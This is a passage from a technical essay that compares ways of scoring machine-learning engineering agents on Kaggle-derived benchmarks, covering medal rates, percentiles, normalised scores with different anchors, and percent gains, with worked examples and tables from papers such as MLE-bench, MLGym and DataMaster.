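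All 31 gold medals came from five of the 17 competitions, and nine competitions produced no medal for any method. The insults contest, which had 50 teams, produced 17 of the golds. Only one of the 18 submissions to it, from Fusion, missed gold, so the contest added about the same amount to every method's gold rate and did little to distinguish them. The rest of the comparison depended on 14 golds in the other four competitions, and a single gold changes a method's rate by 2.0 percentage points.

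Percentiles used far more of the data. In a contest to identify birds from recordings, no method won a medal, but the methods' mean percentiles ranged from 0 to 36.6. Some of that spread came from whether a method produced a valid file, since three never did and received zero.

Invalid files also explain most of Fusion's ten-point lead over AIDE in mean percentile. Among valid submissions, AIDE's mean percentile was 47.0 and Fusion's was 49.1, but 21.6% of AIDE's attempts were invalid, compared with 3.9% of Fusion's. If AIDE had produced valid files as often as Fusion, with the same average quality as its existing valid submissions, its overall mean percentile would have been about 45. So roughly eight of the ten points come from reliability and two from better predictions. Reliability is valuable, but a reader who saw only the overall mean percentile might think that Fusion builds much better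 models.

The choice of measure also affects the paper's main result. All five new methods beat base AIDE on mean percentile, but only Pairwise won more medals or more golds than AIDE. Ko and colleagues have good reasons for preferring percentiles, and they also publish the medal counts. Still, the case for their methods would look much weaker if medals were the main measure.

In the cactus contest, the agent must decide whether an aerial photo contains a cactus. Of the 1,221 teams, 150 have a perfect AUC of 1.0. Bronze is limited to the top 122, so every medal requires a score of 1.0. One submission scored 0.99996, which means it put about four in every 100,000 pairs of photos in the wrong order. It received no medal, although its difference from a perfect score has no practical importance. Its percentile was 87.7, the same as a perfect submission would get when ties don't count as wins.

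Performance on English text normalisation is hard to judge by percentile. The task is to convert written text into the words a person would say, such as "12:47" into "twelve forty-seven". An accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th. Ko and colleagues give this as a case where small score gains move the percentile sharply because many teams have similar scores. But the error rate falls from 3.6% to 1.0%, so a gain of 41 percentile points may be a fair description of the improvement. Rank alone cannot show whether it is, because it doesn't reflect the size of the differences between teams' scores.

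### When to use medals and when to use percentiles

The argument for medals is that they set a demanding standard that many readers already know. Chan and colleagues designed the medal rate to be hard to max out. By their count in October 2024, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. A medal also means the agent did well in at least one specific contest, whereas a mean percentile of 60 could come from an agent that is always slightly above average or from one that alternates between very good and very poor results.

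Moving from the 20th percentile to the 29th also adds as much to an agent's mean percentile as moving from the 90th to the 99th. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that gains get harder near the top, because the agent has to beat increasingly skilled people. An agent can therefore raise its mean percentile by turning terrible results into mediocre ones, which would leave its medal rate unchanged. The medal rate is more relevant for judging whether agents can compete with strong human entrants.

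Hambardzumyan and colleagues nevertheless chose percentile rank as their main measure when they tested AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions (5 low, 20 medium and 5 high complexity). On hard competitions, an agent might improve from the 5th percentile to the 55th without winning a medal, and the medal rate would show none of that progress. They also argue that medal cutoffs amplify noise. In a field of 1,315 teams, 131st place wins bronze and 132nd wins nothing, although their percentiles differ by less than 0.1. If an agent's results tend to fall near the cutoff, luck decides whether each attempt counts as a complete success or a complete failure.

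This argument is strong when researchers compare two versions of an agent, because they need to detect modest improvements from a small number of runs. It applies less well where human scores are tightly packed, as in Playground S3E24. There, a tiny chance difference in score can move the percentile by several points, so percentiles can still be noisy even though they avoid the sudden jump at a medal cutoff.

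Whether AIRA2 beats CobraAgent depends on the measure. After 24 hours, AIRA2's best version had a mean percentile rank of 81.5, compared with 72.7 for CobraAgent. CobraAgent had a higher medal rate (78.9% against 72.2%), although that gap is small enough to be chance. AIRA2 was well ahead on silver or better (65.6% against 53.3%) and on gold (41.1% against 16.7%). Only the standard medal rate puts CobraAgent ahead, because it counts all medals equally. None of these measures accounts for AIRA2 having eight graphics processors to CobraAgent's one.

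CobraAgent's lower percentile suggests that it ranked very low when it failed to win a medal. If its medal-winning attempts averaged the 90th percentile, they would contribute 71 of its 72.7 points, and the remaining fifth of its attempts would average about the 8th percentile. The true split could be different, since a bronze in a small field can be as low as the 60th percentile, but the example shows why it is useful to report both medal rate and average percentile.

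The measures often agree. Du and colleagues added components to their agent one at a time and ran each version once on MLE-bench Lite. From the simplest version to the complete one, the medal rate rose from 40.91% to 68.12%, the above-median rate from 68.18% to 86.36%, and the beat ratio from 65.33% to 78.33%. All three rose at every step, so the versions rank in the same order on every measure, although the size of the improvement differs.

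The same paper shows that agents with equal medal rates can differ in their raw scores. On the 15 high-complexity competitions, AutoMLGen and two rivals, ML-Master and Neo, each won medals in 24.4% of attempts. But when Du and colleagues compared the average raw scores in each competition, AutoMLGen had the better score more often than either rival.

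## Placing a score between the worst and best human results

Medals and percentiles depend only on the order of the scores. To also account for the gaps between scores, researchers can place the agent's score on a scale set by two human results. The simplest version puts the worst human score in the competition at 0 and the best at 1.

### The formula

Let x be the agent's score, w the worst human score and b the best. The conversion should be a straight line, s = mx + c, with s = 0 at x = w and s = 1 at x = b. That gives two conditions, mw + c = 0 and mb + c = 1. Subtracting the first from the second gives m = 1/(b − w), so c = −w/(b − w), and

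s = (x − w)/(b − w)

The worst–best score is the agent's distance from the worst human result divided by the distance between the worst and best human results. If the human AUCs run from 0.50 to 0.90 and the agent gets 0.80, its score is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75.

The formula needs no change when lower is better. Suppose the worst human RMSE is 10, the best is 1 and the agent gets 4. Then

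s = (4 − 10)/(1 − 10) = −6/−9 = 0.67

The numerator and denominator are both negative, so the signs cancel. The evaluation code still needs the metric's direction to identify the worst human score. If it always took the smallest number as w and the largest as b, this agent would get (4 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.33, and better agents would get lower scores.

The values have these meanings:

- At 0, the agent ties with the worst human, and at 1 it ties with the best.
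- Below 0, the agent does worse than every human. An RMSE of 13 gives −0.33.
- Above 1, the agent beats every human. An RMSE of 0.5 gives 1.06.

Even a perfect RMSE of 0 scores only 1.11 on this scale, but there is no lower limit.

A score of 0.67 means that the agent's result is two thirds of the way from the worst human result to the best, measured in the units of the metric. The share of teams it beat can be very different. If one team had an RMSE of 10 and the other 99 ranged from 1 to 2, an agent with an RMSE of 4 would score 0.67 but beat only one team.

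### Changing the units or the metric

A linear change of units leaves the score alone. Replace every score x with kx + h, where k is any number except zero:

((kx + h) − (kw + h))/((kb + h) − (kw + h)) = k(x − w)/(k(b − w)) = s

A score's position between the worst and best human results is therefore the same whether the organiser records house prices in dollars or thousands of dollars (k = 0.001, h = 0), and whether the organiser reports accuracy or the error rate (k = −1, h = 1).

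A curved change does alter it. Mean squared error is the square of RMSE, so the three scores in the example become 100, 1 and 16:

s = (16 − 100)/(1 − 100) = 84/99 = 0.85

If the organiser had used the logarithm of RMSE, the agent would score 0.40. The agent's predictions and rank are the same in all three cases. Squaring stretches the gaps between large errors, which moves the worst team further from everyone else and makes the agent look closer to the best. Taking logarithms stretches the gaps between small errors, which makes the agent look further from the best.

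Only straight-line changes are safe. Suppose a function g leaves every worst–best score unchanged, so that (g(x) − g(w))/(g(b) − g(w)) = (x − w)/(b − w) for all x. Rearranging gives

g(x) = g(w) + (x − w) × (g(b) − g(w))/(b − w)

which is a straight line in x. A worst–best score of 0.67 therefore reflects both the quality of the predictions and the organiser's choice of formula. In the chemistry contest, where the metric is already a logarithm, the same predictions would get a different score if the organisers had used the plain average error.

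### What one bad file does

Log loss shows the main weakness of the worst–best score. In theory log loss has no upper limit, but scoring programs commonly replace a probability of 0 with a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁵, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. A team that was completely confident and wrong about every case would then score −ln(10⁻¹⁵), or about 34.5.

Suppose one team submitted such a file. The rest of the leaderboard is ordinary, with a median of 0.50, a gold threshold of 0.30 and a best score of 0.25. The last column of the table uses the same formula, with the median mapped to 0 and the gold threshold to 1.

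| Result | Log loss | Worst–best score | Median–gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst human | 34.5 | 0 | −170 |
| 0.5 for every case | 0.693 | 0.987 | −0.97 |
| The agent | 0.60 | 0.990 | −0.5 |
| Median human | 0.50 | 0.993 | 0 |
| Gold threshold | 0.30 | 0.9985 | 1 |
| Best human | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

The agent does worse than the median human but scores 0.990. A gold-level agent scores 0.9985, which is 0.0085 higher. Even a submission that gives every case a probability of 0.5, and so contains no information about the cases, scores 0.987.

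Now remove the worst team, and suppose the next worst has a log loss of 0.80. The agent's score falls from 0.99 to 0.36 and the gold-level agent's falls to 0.91. Nothing about the agent has changed, and its percentile would barely move. To see why the effect is so large, look at how far the agent falls short of 1:

1 − s = (x − b)/(w − b)

As the worst score moves away from the best, the denominator grows and everybody else's shortfall shrinks towards zero.

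How much a very bad submission can widen the range between the worst and best scores depends on the metric. AUC cannot fall below 0, so the effect is limited. If the best AUC is 0.90 and the worst team guessed at random, scoring 0.50, the range is 0.40. A submission that ranks every case backwards would widen it only to 0.90. RMSE and log loss have no maximum, so a bad submission can widen their ranges much further.

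The same compression happens when the scale runs from the worst agent to the best, as in TML-bench. In a contest on predicting which bank customers will leave, Pinchuk reports a best median AUC of 0.928 with the longest time limit. Several models scored above 0.92, but one scored only 0.813. If 0.813 is set to 0 and 0.928 to 1, an AUC of 0.920 becomes 0.93. In another contest, the leading models' RMSEs were within a few ten-thousandths of each other, near 0.0562. If all the models had been that close, the formula would still have spread them from 0 to 1. Pinchuk prefers this method to ranks because it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within a contest. It does, but the same gap can change the score by very different amounts in two contests.

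Using the median and gold threshold avoids the distortion from the bad human file. The agent's −0.5 shows that it is below the median, and the gold-level agent gets 1. However, a bad file from the agent now gets −170, which would dominate a plain average of its results across competitions. Researchers who use a lower anchor in the middle of the field therefore need a rule for very low scores. They could instead replace the worst human score with, say, the score at the 10th percentile, which a few broken files cannot change very much.

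### The number of entrants

The worst and best human scores both tend to become more extreme as more teams enter. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve. Among 50 teams, the best is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean and the worst about 2.25 below. Among 1,000 teams, both distances average about 3.24. An agent 2.25 standard deviations above the mean would typically match the winner of the small field and get 1. In the large field it would get (2.25 + 3.24)/6.48 = 0.85, even though the typical human is equally good in both.

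Real leaderboards are less symmetrical than a bell curve because there are more ways to submit an extremely bad file than an extremely good one. They also include people who uploaded one file and gave up. If one team in 500 leaves a broken file as its final entry, a field of 50 teams has about a 10% chance of including at least one such team. The chance would be more than 99% in the contest on telling icebergs from ships, which had 3,330 teams.

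An agent could therefore score higher in a large competition than in a small one because somebody in the large one made a mistake. Percentiles are much less sensitive to this, since adding teams of the same mixed ability leaves an agent's expected percentile roughly unchanged.

### Problems with the best score

The best human score may be perfect, as in the cactus contest, where 150 teams share an AUC of 1.0. An agent can then tie for a normalized score of 1 but can't exceed it. In other contests the winner may have exploited leaked test labels, and an agent that doesn't use them has little chance of reaching 1. Luck also matters, because the top team among thousands probably had a model that happened to suit that particular test set unusually well.

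Some tasks have no suitable leaderboard, so researchers have to supply the "human best" themselves. This is the case for much of MLGym, a suite of machine-learning tasks that range from image classification to simple games. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, used it to test ARTS, an agent that reads the code and logs of its earlier experiments before choosing which one to build on. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, used it to test a team of agents that continue to train while they work on a task. Both papers measure from the baseline, which is the score of the starting solution, to the human best:

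normalised score = (agent − baseline)/(human best − baseline)

Both papers give a baseline accuracy of 0.766 and a human best of 0.830 for MLGym's Titanic task, which is to predict who survived the shipwreck. The five methods that Tang and colleagues compared all had accuracies between 0.921 and 0.972. The formula would give them scores between 2.4 and 3.2, but Tang and colleagues cap scores at 1, so all five get 1 and the task does not distinguish them.

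Another problem with the Titanic anchors is that when Tang and colleagues measured the baseline again, they got 0.943, well above the supposed human best. They reasonably kept 0.766 for the normalised scores, because with a baseline of 0.943, higher raw scores would have produced lower normalised scores. MELD's 0.972 would have become −0.26, while the 0.921 of a rival agent, AIRA, would have become 0.19.

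Juneja and colleagues do not appear to cap scores at 1, the level of the best human result, and Titanic has a large effect on their results. ARTS*, a version of their agent with a small language model that trains during the search, has a mean normalised score of 1.01 across the 12 MLGym tasks, although it fell short of the best human result on ten of them. Its Titanic accuracy of 0.998 contributes a score of about 3.6, and without Titanic the published results give a mean of about 0.77. Titanic matters much less to the paper's claim that training helps. The same small model scored 0.72 without the extra training, or about 0.52 if Titanic is left out, so the improvement is similar either way.

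The two papers also use different anchors for some of the same tasks. In MetaMaze, for example, a program must find its way through a maze it can only partly see. Juneja and colleagues put the best human reward at 52.5, while Tang and colleagues put it at 100. ARTS* earned a reward of 53.0 in Juneja's paper, which converts to a score of 1.01 with that paper's anchors, just above the best human, but 0.41 with Tang's.

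Even a genuine Kaggle record can be a poor anchor if the agents face a harder task. In the chemistry contest, the best human score is −3.24, and lower is better. Tang and colleagues' starting solution scored 1.24 and MELD scored 1.16, so MELD covered less than 2% of the distance from the starting solution to the human record. A likely reason is that MLE-bench's version leaves out the coordinates of the test molecules, which the human entrants had.

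### Crowded leaderboards

Moving both anchors towards the middle of the field causes trouble when most teams have nearly the same score. MLE-bench's maintainers list three competitions as crowded, meaning the top and median scores are almost equal. These competitions are the toxic comments contest and two of Kaggle's Tabular Playground practice contests.

In the toxic comments contest, the median AUC is 0.9808 and the gold threshold is 0.9874, so the denominator of a median–gold score is only 0.0066. The five agents that Tang and colleagues ran on it had AUCs between 0.9789 and 0.9805. Their median–gold scores are between −0.29 and −0.05, while the starting solution, with an AUC of 0.9712, has a score of −1.45. If MLE-bench's new test set were slightly easier than Kaggle's and raised every agent's AUC by 0.003, their median–gold scores would rise by 0.45.

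The cactus contest is a more extreme case, with a median of 0.9991 and a gold threshold of 1.0. An agent with an AUC of 0.98 gets about −21. If a few hundred more teams had reached a perfect score, the median would also have been 1.0, and the formula would have divided by zero.

Setting the lower anchor far below the competitors' scores avoids this, but then the differences between the agents nearly disappear. On a scale from random guessing (an AUC of 0.5) at 0 to gold at 1, the five agents in the toxic comments contest score between 0.983 and 0.986. Whether a gap of 0.0016 in AUC is important depends on how much the scores vary between runs and how the predictions will be used, and neither scale measures these.

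### The anchors that benchmarks use

Scores of this kind were already common in research on game-playing programs. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program to play 49 Atari video games, whose points are no more comparable than Kaggle's metrics. For each game they calculated

100 × (program − random play)/(human − random play)

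The human score came from a professional games tester. In Breakout, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and the program 401.2, which gives the program a score of 1,327%. Its score in Boxing was 1,707%, but the tester earned only 4.2 points more than random play (4.3 against 0.1). A small denominator could therefore inflate scores in Atari too. Random play was still a better lower anchor than the worst human score, because it gives about the same result however many people compete.

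*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* adapts the Atari formula to Kaggle. Its gold-normalized score is

100 × (x − x₀)/(x_gold − x₀)

where x_gold is the gold threshold and x₀ is the score of a "do-nothing" submission. For AUC, x₀ is 0.5. For log loss, it is the score from giving every case the overall frequencies of the outcomes. For a contest on finding the words that carry a tweet's sentiment, it is the score from returning each tweet unchanged.

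The researchers chose gold over a perfect score as the upper anchor because the distance between the two varies so much:

| Contest | Metric | Do-nothing | Gold | Perfect | Gold's share of the way to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot answer people prefer | Log loss | 1.096 | 0.984 | 0 | 10% |
| Sentiment in tweets | Word overlap | 0.593 | 0.727 | 1 | 33% |
| Icebergs and ships | Log loss | 0.693 | 0.114 | 0 | 84% |
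| Tabular Playground, May 2022 | AUC | 0.5 | 0.998 | 1 | 99.6% |

People's preferences between two chatbot answers are hard to predict, so presumably no one can achieve a log loss near 0. An agent with a log loss of 1.04 has gone 5% of the way to a perfect score but 50% of the way to gold, and the second figure describes its performance more fairly. Scores above 100 are not capped.

The gold-normalized score still compresses differences among strong agents. On MLE-bench Lite, the paper's own agent, MLEvolver, averaged 98.1, even though it missed gold in 12 of the 22 competitions. AIDE's average was only 1.4% lower, but it won 13 medals, seven of them gold, while MLEvolver won 16, ten of them gold. The agents also saw their graded score after every attempt, and the best of 100 attempts counted, so the averages are higher than they would be under MLE-bench's normal rules.

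Chan and colleagues used a similar scale in the original MLE-bench paper, for a plot comparing GPT-4o's results with its familiarity with each competition. They put Kaggle's sample submission at 0 and the gold threshold at 1. But a sample submission only shows entrants the file format, so its score can be almost anything. If half the cases in the invented log-loss contest are positive, a sample file with 0.5 in every row scores 0.69, and the agent at 0.60 gets 0.24. A sample file with 0 in every row scores about 17.3, and the same agent gets 0.98.

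Baselines vary just as much. In a materials-science contest where lower errors are better, Juneja and colleagues list a baseline of 1.000 and Tang and colleagues list 0.1086, with the same human best of 0.051. ARTS had an error of 0.064, which gives a score of 0.99 with the first baseline and 0.77 with the second. For Spaceship Titanic, a practice contest with two possible outcomes, Juneja and colleagues use a baseline accuracy of 0 and a human best of 0.828, so an agent guessing at random would score about 0.60. DSBench also measures from a baseline to the best human score, and counts anything below the baseline as 0.

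*IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a human result at the bottom of the scale. Its tasks come from 25 recent Kaggle notebooks, and in each task a language model plays a user who guides the agent through a data analysis. The notebook's score maps to 0, and the theoretical optimum, such as an accuracy of 1 or an error of 0, maps to 1. (The paper's formula for accuracy has "lower bound" where it must mean "upper bound".) A score of 0.5 means the agent closed half the gap between the notebook's score and the optimum.

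On this scale, the same shortfall in accuracy lowers an agent's score more when the notebook is better. An agent with an accuracy three percentage points below the notebook's gets −0.075 if the notebook's accuracy was 0.60, and −1.5 if it was 0.98. All six models that Li and colleagues tested had negative averages over their valid submissions, from −0.025 for OpenAI's o4-mini to −1.315 for DeepSeek-R1. If the notebook is perfect, the formula's denominator is zero, so Li and colleagues suggest giving 0 to an agent that is also perfect and a negative score, such as −1, to any other.

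The next table uses each pair of anchors to score the agent with a log loss of 0.60. We assume that the sample file, the do-nothing submission and the baseline all have a log loss of 0.693, that the human notebook has 0.50, and that log losses in a group of agents range from 0.90 to 0.40.

| Scored as 0 | Scored as 1 | Used by | The agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst human (34.5) | Best human (0.25) | | 0.99 |
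| Median human (0.50) | Gold threshold (0.30) | | −0.50 |
| Sample submission (0.693) | Gold threshold (0.30) | Chan and colleagues, in one plot | 0.24 |
| Do-nothing submission (0.693) | Gold threshold (0.30) | *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, as a score out of 100 | 0.24 |
| Baseline (0.693) | Best human (0.25) | Juneja and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, DSBench | 0.21 |
| Human notebook (0.50) | Theoretical optimum (0) | Li and colleagues | −0.20 |
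| Worst agent (0.90) | Best agent (0.40) | Pinchuk | 0.60 |

The same predictions score anywhere from −0.50 to 0.99 depending on the anchors, so a normalised score can't be interpreted unless the paper states both. None of the benchmarks in the table uses the worst human score, probably because it is easily distorted. The do-nothing submission is the most dependable lower anchor of the seven, since anyone can recompute it and it doesn't depend on who entered. The gold threshold is a steadier upper anchor than the best score because a single freak result can move the threshold by only one place. The difficulty of reaching it still varies between competitions, because Kaggle's limit for gold depends on the number of teams.

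## What gains and ratios show and hide

A gain is the difference between two results, such as an agent's first and best scores. A ratio is one result divided by another. Authors use each word for several formulas, so two gains of 20% may not be comparable.

A gain in medal rate can be reported in percentage points or as a relative increase. *DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent, which improves a model by changing only its data, improves the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite by 32.27%. That figure is the difference in percentage points between 35.91% and 68.18%, and the relative increase is 90%. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* reports a relative increase of 23.1%, based on its agent's 16 medals to AIDE's 13. The same gain is 13.6 percentage points.

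### Formulas for gains

The simplest gain is the percent improvement over a starting script. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, used it to test a small language model that they had trained to do machine-learning engineering:

Δr = β × (m_avg − m_init)/m_init

Here m_init is the starting script's score and m_avg is the agent's average score over eight runs. The factor β is +1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower scores are better. If the script has an RMSE of 0.10 and the agent averages 0.08, then Δr = −(0.08 − 0.10)/0.10 = 0.20, or 20%.

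DataMaster's normalized gain divides the improvement by a distance on the human leaderboard instead:

normalized gain = 100 × (best − initial)/|gold − median|

If lower scores are better, the numerator becomes initial − best. A gain of 100% means the agent's score improved by the distance from the median human score to the gold threshold. The agent didn't necessarily start at the median or finish at gold.

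Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compare agents on 18 research tasks that have no human leaderboard, so they divide by the metric's theoretical range:

improvement = max(0, (agent − baseline)/|best possible − worst possible|)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.73 gives a score of 0.28. For metrics where lower is better, the numerator is baseline − agent. Any result worse than the baseline counts as 0, so an agent that lowered performance gets the same score as one that changed nothing.

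Three of the 18 tasks use metrics with no worst possible value. For these, Zou and colleagues use the baseline instead, so the formula gives the share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score that the agent covers. They warn that their overall average therefore mixes scales.

One of the three tasks is to make a language model forget some of its training material. The metric is −log₁₀(p), where p comes from a statistical test that compares the model with one that never saw the material. The baseline is 166.8 and a perfect score is 0. The agent The AI Scientist v1 achieved an improvement of 0.968, by far its highest on any task. That leaves a score of about 5.3, or a p of roughly 5 in a million, so the test still easily distinguishes the two models. Reaching even the usual threshold of p = 0.05 would take an improvement of 0.992.

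Researchers also use gains as rewards when they train agents. After each successful edit to the code, ML-Agent's reward is

(m_after − m_before)/(m_best − m_init)

where m_best is the best human score. This is a different formula from the Δr that Liu and colleagues use to report results. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) rewards the difference between successive scores on a fixed scale, which runs from 0 to 1 for AUC. Log loss has no upper limit, so for a contest on identifying the authors of horror stories, the researchers set the worst score at 1.5 after looking at human submissions. Their table gives the best score as 1.0, which must be a slip if the scale is meant to stop at 1, because a log loss of 0.20 would then get a normalised score of 2.6.

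### Ratios and the position of zero

A plain ratio divides the agent's score by a reference score. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) give an agent the code and data from a published paper, but not the paper's new method, and then divide the agent's score by that method's score. A ratio of 1 means the agent matched the paper. For a Kaggle contest, the natural reference is the best human score.

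The result depends on where zero lies. Suppose the agent has an AUC of 0.90 and the best human has 0.99:

- Measured from zero, the ratio is 0.90/0.99 = 0.91.
- Measured from chance, which is an AUC of 0.50, it is 0.40/0.49 = 0.82.
- As a ratio of errors, meaning the distances from a perfect score, it is 0.01/0.10 = 0.10.

The agent is 91%, 82% or 10% as good as the best human, and all three calculations are correct. The first two have the form

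(x − z)/(b − z)

which is the worst–best formula with z, the point that counts as zero, in place of the worst human score. Again, moving z further from b brings the result closer to 1. Almost nobody submits a model with an AUC near 0, so a ratio measured from zero gives the agent credit for a stretch of the scale that guessing would cover.

If z is the score of the starting solution, the formula gives the share of the baseline-to-best gap that the agent closed. With a starting AUC of 0.85, the same agent closed 0.05/0.14, or 36%, of the gap.

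An agent can have a high plain ratio without improving on the starting code. If the starting code has an accuracy of 0.80, the published method has 0.84 and the agent ends with 0.78, the ratio is 0.93, but the share of the gap closed is −50%. This matters for ResearchGym, where an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in only one of 15 runs. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that count as well as the ratios.

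Metrics where lower is better need the ratio inverted, or an agent with twice the best human's error would score 2. Metrics that can be negative are a bigger problem. In the chemistry contest with the logarithmic metric, the best human score is −3.24, so an agent that scores 1.16 has a ratio of −0.36. Percent gains also fail there. An agent that improves from −1.00 to −1.50 gets a Δr of −50%, because β corrects for the metric's direction but not for a negative starting score.

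*iML* (2026), which describes an agent tested on MLE-bench, avoids upside-down ratios by turning every metric into a score where higher is better. AUC and accuracy stay as they are, and an error x becomes e^(−x). For log loss, the result is meaningful because it equals the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes. For errors with units, the result is arbitrary because it depends on the unit. An RMSE of $3,536 becomes practically 0, but the same error recorded as 3.536 thousand dollars becomes 0.03.

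DataMaster's overcome rate is a ratio of a different sort, because it divides one count by another:

overcome rate = 100 × (attempts that beat the first solution)/(attempts)

An attempt counts in full however small its improvement, and human scores play no part.

### Percent gains across different metrics

Suppose an agent raises an AUC from 0.980 to 0.985 in one contest and cuts a log loss from 0.60 to 0.45 in another. The improvements are about 0.5% and 25%, so the second looks about fifty times as large. But if the median and gold AUCs are 0.02 apart, the first improvement equals a quarter of that gap. If the median log loss is 0.50 and the gold is 0.30, the second equals three quarters of the gap, so by this measure it is only three times as large.

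Most of the mismatch arises because the percent gain in AUC is measured from zero. The distance from a perfect AUC fell by 25%, from 0.020 to 0.015, the same percentage as the log loss.

The starting score also limits the possible gain. For a metric with a maximum of 1, the largest possible gain is (1 − m_init)/m_init. This is 2% for a starting score of 0.98 and 900% for a starting score of 0.10.

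ML-Agent's results are as uneven as this suggests. Its average gain across 13 tasks was 16.40%, but three tasks account for three quarters of the summed gains: identifying individual whales in photos (72.89%), cleaning up scanned documents (52.38%) and the standard image-classification task CIFAR-10 (33.80%). No other gain exceeded 14%, and the gain in the toxic comments contest was 0.01%.

The whale contest gives a score from 0 to 1 for placing the right whale high among five guesses. The average score rose by 72.89%, so it must have started below 0.58. The toxic comments contest uses AUC, and its median human score is 0.9808, so even a perfect model would beat the median human by only 2%. The two gains are therefore a poor guide to which task ML-Agent handled better.

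The whale contest also accounts for almost all of ML-Agent's lead in the paper's main comparison, though ML-Agent is still impressive for its size. Liu and colleagues report that ML-Agent, whose language model has 7 billion parameters, outperforms agents using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The best of those agents averaged 13.13%, about three points behind. Without the whale contest, ML-Agent averages 11.7% and the best DeepSeek-R1 agent averages 11.4%.

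Percent gains on errors are lopsided as well. An error can't fall below 0, so the gain can't exceed 100%, but there is no limit to how much worse an error can get. On a leaf-classification task scored by log loss, AIDE with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a gain of −84.25%, with a spread of ±223.17 across its eight runs. A single run with a log loss seven or eight times the starting script's could produce these figures if the other seven runs stayed close to the script's score. AIDE's average gain over all 13 tasks was 11.35%, compared with ML-Agent's 16.40%. Without the leaf task, AIDE would be ahead, 19.3% to 16.6%.

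*NatureBench* (2026), which compares agents with published scientific results, has the same problem. It measures the agent's gap from the published result, scaled by that result. The median gap ranged from −0.007 for the best agent to −0.40 for the worst, but a few extremely negative values pulled every agent's mean far below its median.

### DataMaster's results on 17 contests

DataMaster starts from a fixed training program and builds a tree of attempts. Some steps search for outside datasets, while others clean and combine the data, retrain the model and get a score. The first solution comes from an earlier agent, ML-Master 2.0, with its data-handling code removed.

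The table lists the 17 contests for which Du and colleagues give a normalized gain. The percent gain is each improvement divided by the first score. An arrow (↓) marks contests where lower scores are better.

| Contest | First score | Best score | Percent gain | Normalized gain | Overcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds in recordings | 0.86753 | 0.93870 | 8.2% | 102.33% | 85.71% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.92106 | 0.96239 | 4.5% | 99.36% | 20.00% |
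| Transparent conductors ↓ | 0.06033 | 0.05207 | 13.7% | 59.04% | 88.89% |
| English text normalisation | 0.99285 | 0.99575 | 0.3% | 42.21% | 86.70% |
| Plant disease | 0.98142 | 0.99350 | 1.2% | 40.48% | 80.00% |
| Leaf species ↓ | 0.02367 | 0.00004 | 99.8% | 21.81% | 92.90% |
| Horror authors ↓ | 0.23456 | 0.19931 | 15.0% | 13.89% | 60.00% |
| Russian text normalisation | 0.97232 | 0.97393 | 0.2% | 11.33% | 60.00% |
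| Dogs and cats ↓ | 0.01028 | 0.00331 | 67.8% | 8.36% | 87.50% |
| Requests for free pizza | 0.62265 | 0.64955 | 4.3% | 7.09% | 76.92% |
| Dog breeds ↓ | 0.46888 | 0.44098 | 6.0% | 5.92% | 57.89% |
| Scanned documents ↓ | 0.03622 | 0.03341 | 7.8% | 5.08% | 14.30% |
| Tabular Playground, May 2022 | 0.99477 | 0.99583 | 0.1% | 4.15% | 81.25% |
| Whale calls | 0.98777 | 0.99109 | 0.3% | 2.67% | 88.00% |
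| Tabular Playground, December 2021 | 0.96330 | 0.96338 | 0.01% | 2.52% | 58.80% |
| Cacti in aerial photos | 0.99999 | 1.00000 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 40.00% |
| Insults in online comments | 0.95637 | 0.95637 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the bird contest, the best attempt improved the score by slightly more than the gap between the median and gold-medal scores, and 85.71% of attempts beat the first solution.

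For diabetic eye disease, the normalized gain was almost as large, but only one attempt in five beat the first solution. If attempts were independent, two would have a 36% chance of producing any improvement. The pattern was reversed for whale calls, where 88% of attempts helped but the best covered less than 3% of the distance from median to gold. On the scanned documents, the agent improved rarely and only slightly. Its overcome rate there, 14.3%, is probably one success in seven attempts.

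Percent gain and normalized gain differ widely in the leaf contest. DataMaster removed 99.8% of the log loss, the largest percent gain in the table, but its normalized gain was 21.81%. The published figures imply a median-to-gold distance of about 0.108, while the first solution's log loss was already 0.024. Even a perfect model would have had a normalized gain of only 21.8%, so DataMaster achieved nearly all the possible improvement.

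Du and colleagues note that no contest has a negative gain, which follows from how they define the best score. In the insults contest, no later attempt beat the first solution and the best score equals the first, so the first solution must be a candidate for the best score. The gain therefore can't be negative, even if every later attempt scores worse.

The choice of contests also affects the results. According to the paper, five of the 22 contests in MLE-bench Lite had no valid first submission, but its full list of scores shows only four. The fifth, on detecting skin cancer, improved from 0.90303 to 0.91516 but is missing from the gain results. In the other four, DataMaster turned a solution with no valid score into a working one. This is arguably the most useful improvement of all, but a gain can't be calculated without a starting score.

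### Starting level, final level and cost

A gain doesn't show the agent's starting or final score. DataMaster's worst result in the table is for the insults contest, with zeros in all three measures, but its AUC was 0.956 from the start, far above the gold threshold of 0.8332. In the pizza contest, it gained 7.09% and most attempts helped, but its final AUC of 0.650 was below the bronze threshold of 0.6921.

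In the cactus contest, only a perfect AUC wins a medal. Improving from 0.99999 to 1.00000 would take an agent from no medal to gold, but the published gain is 0.00%.

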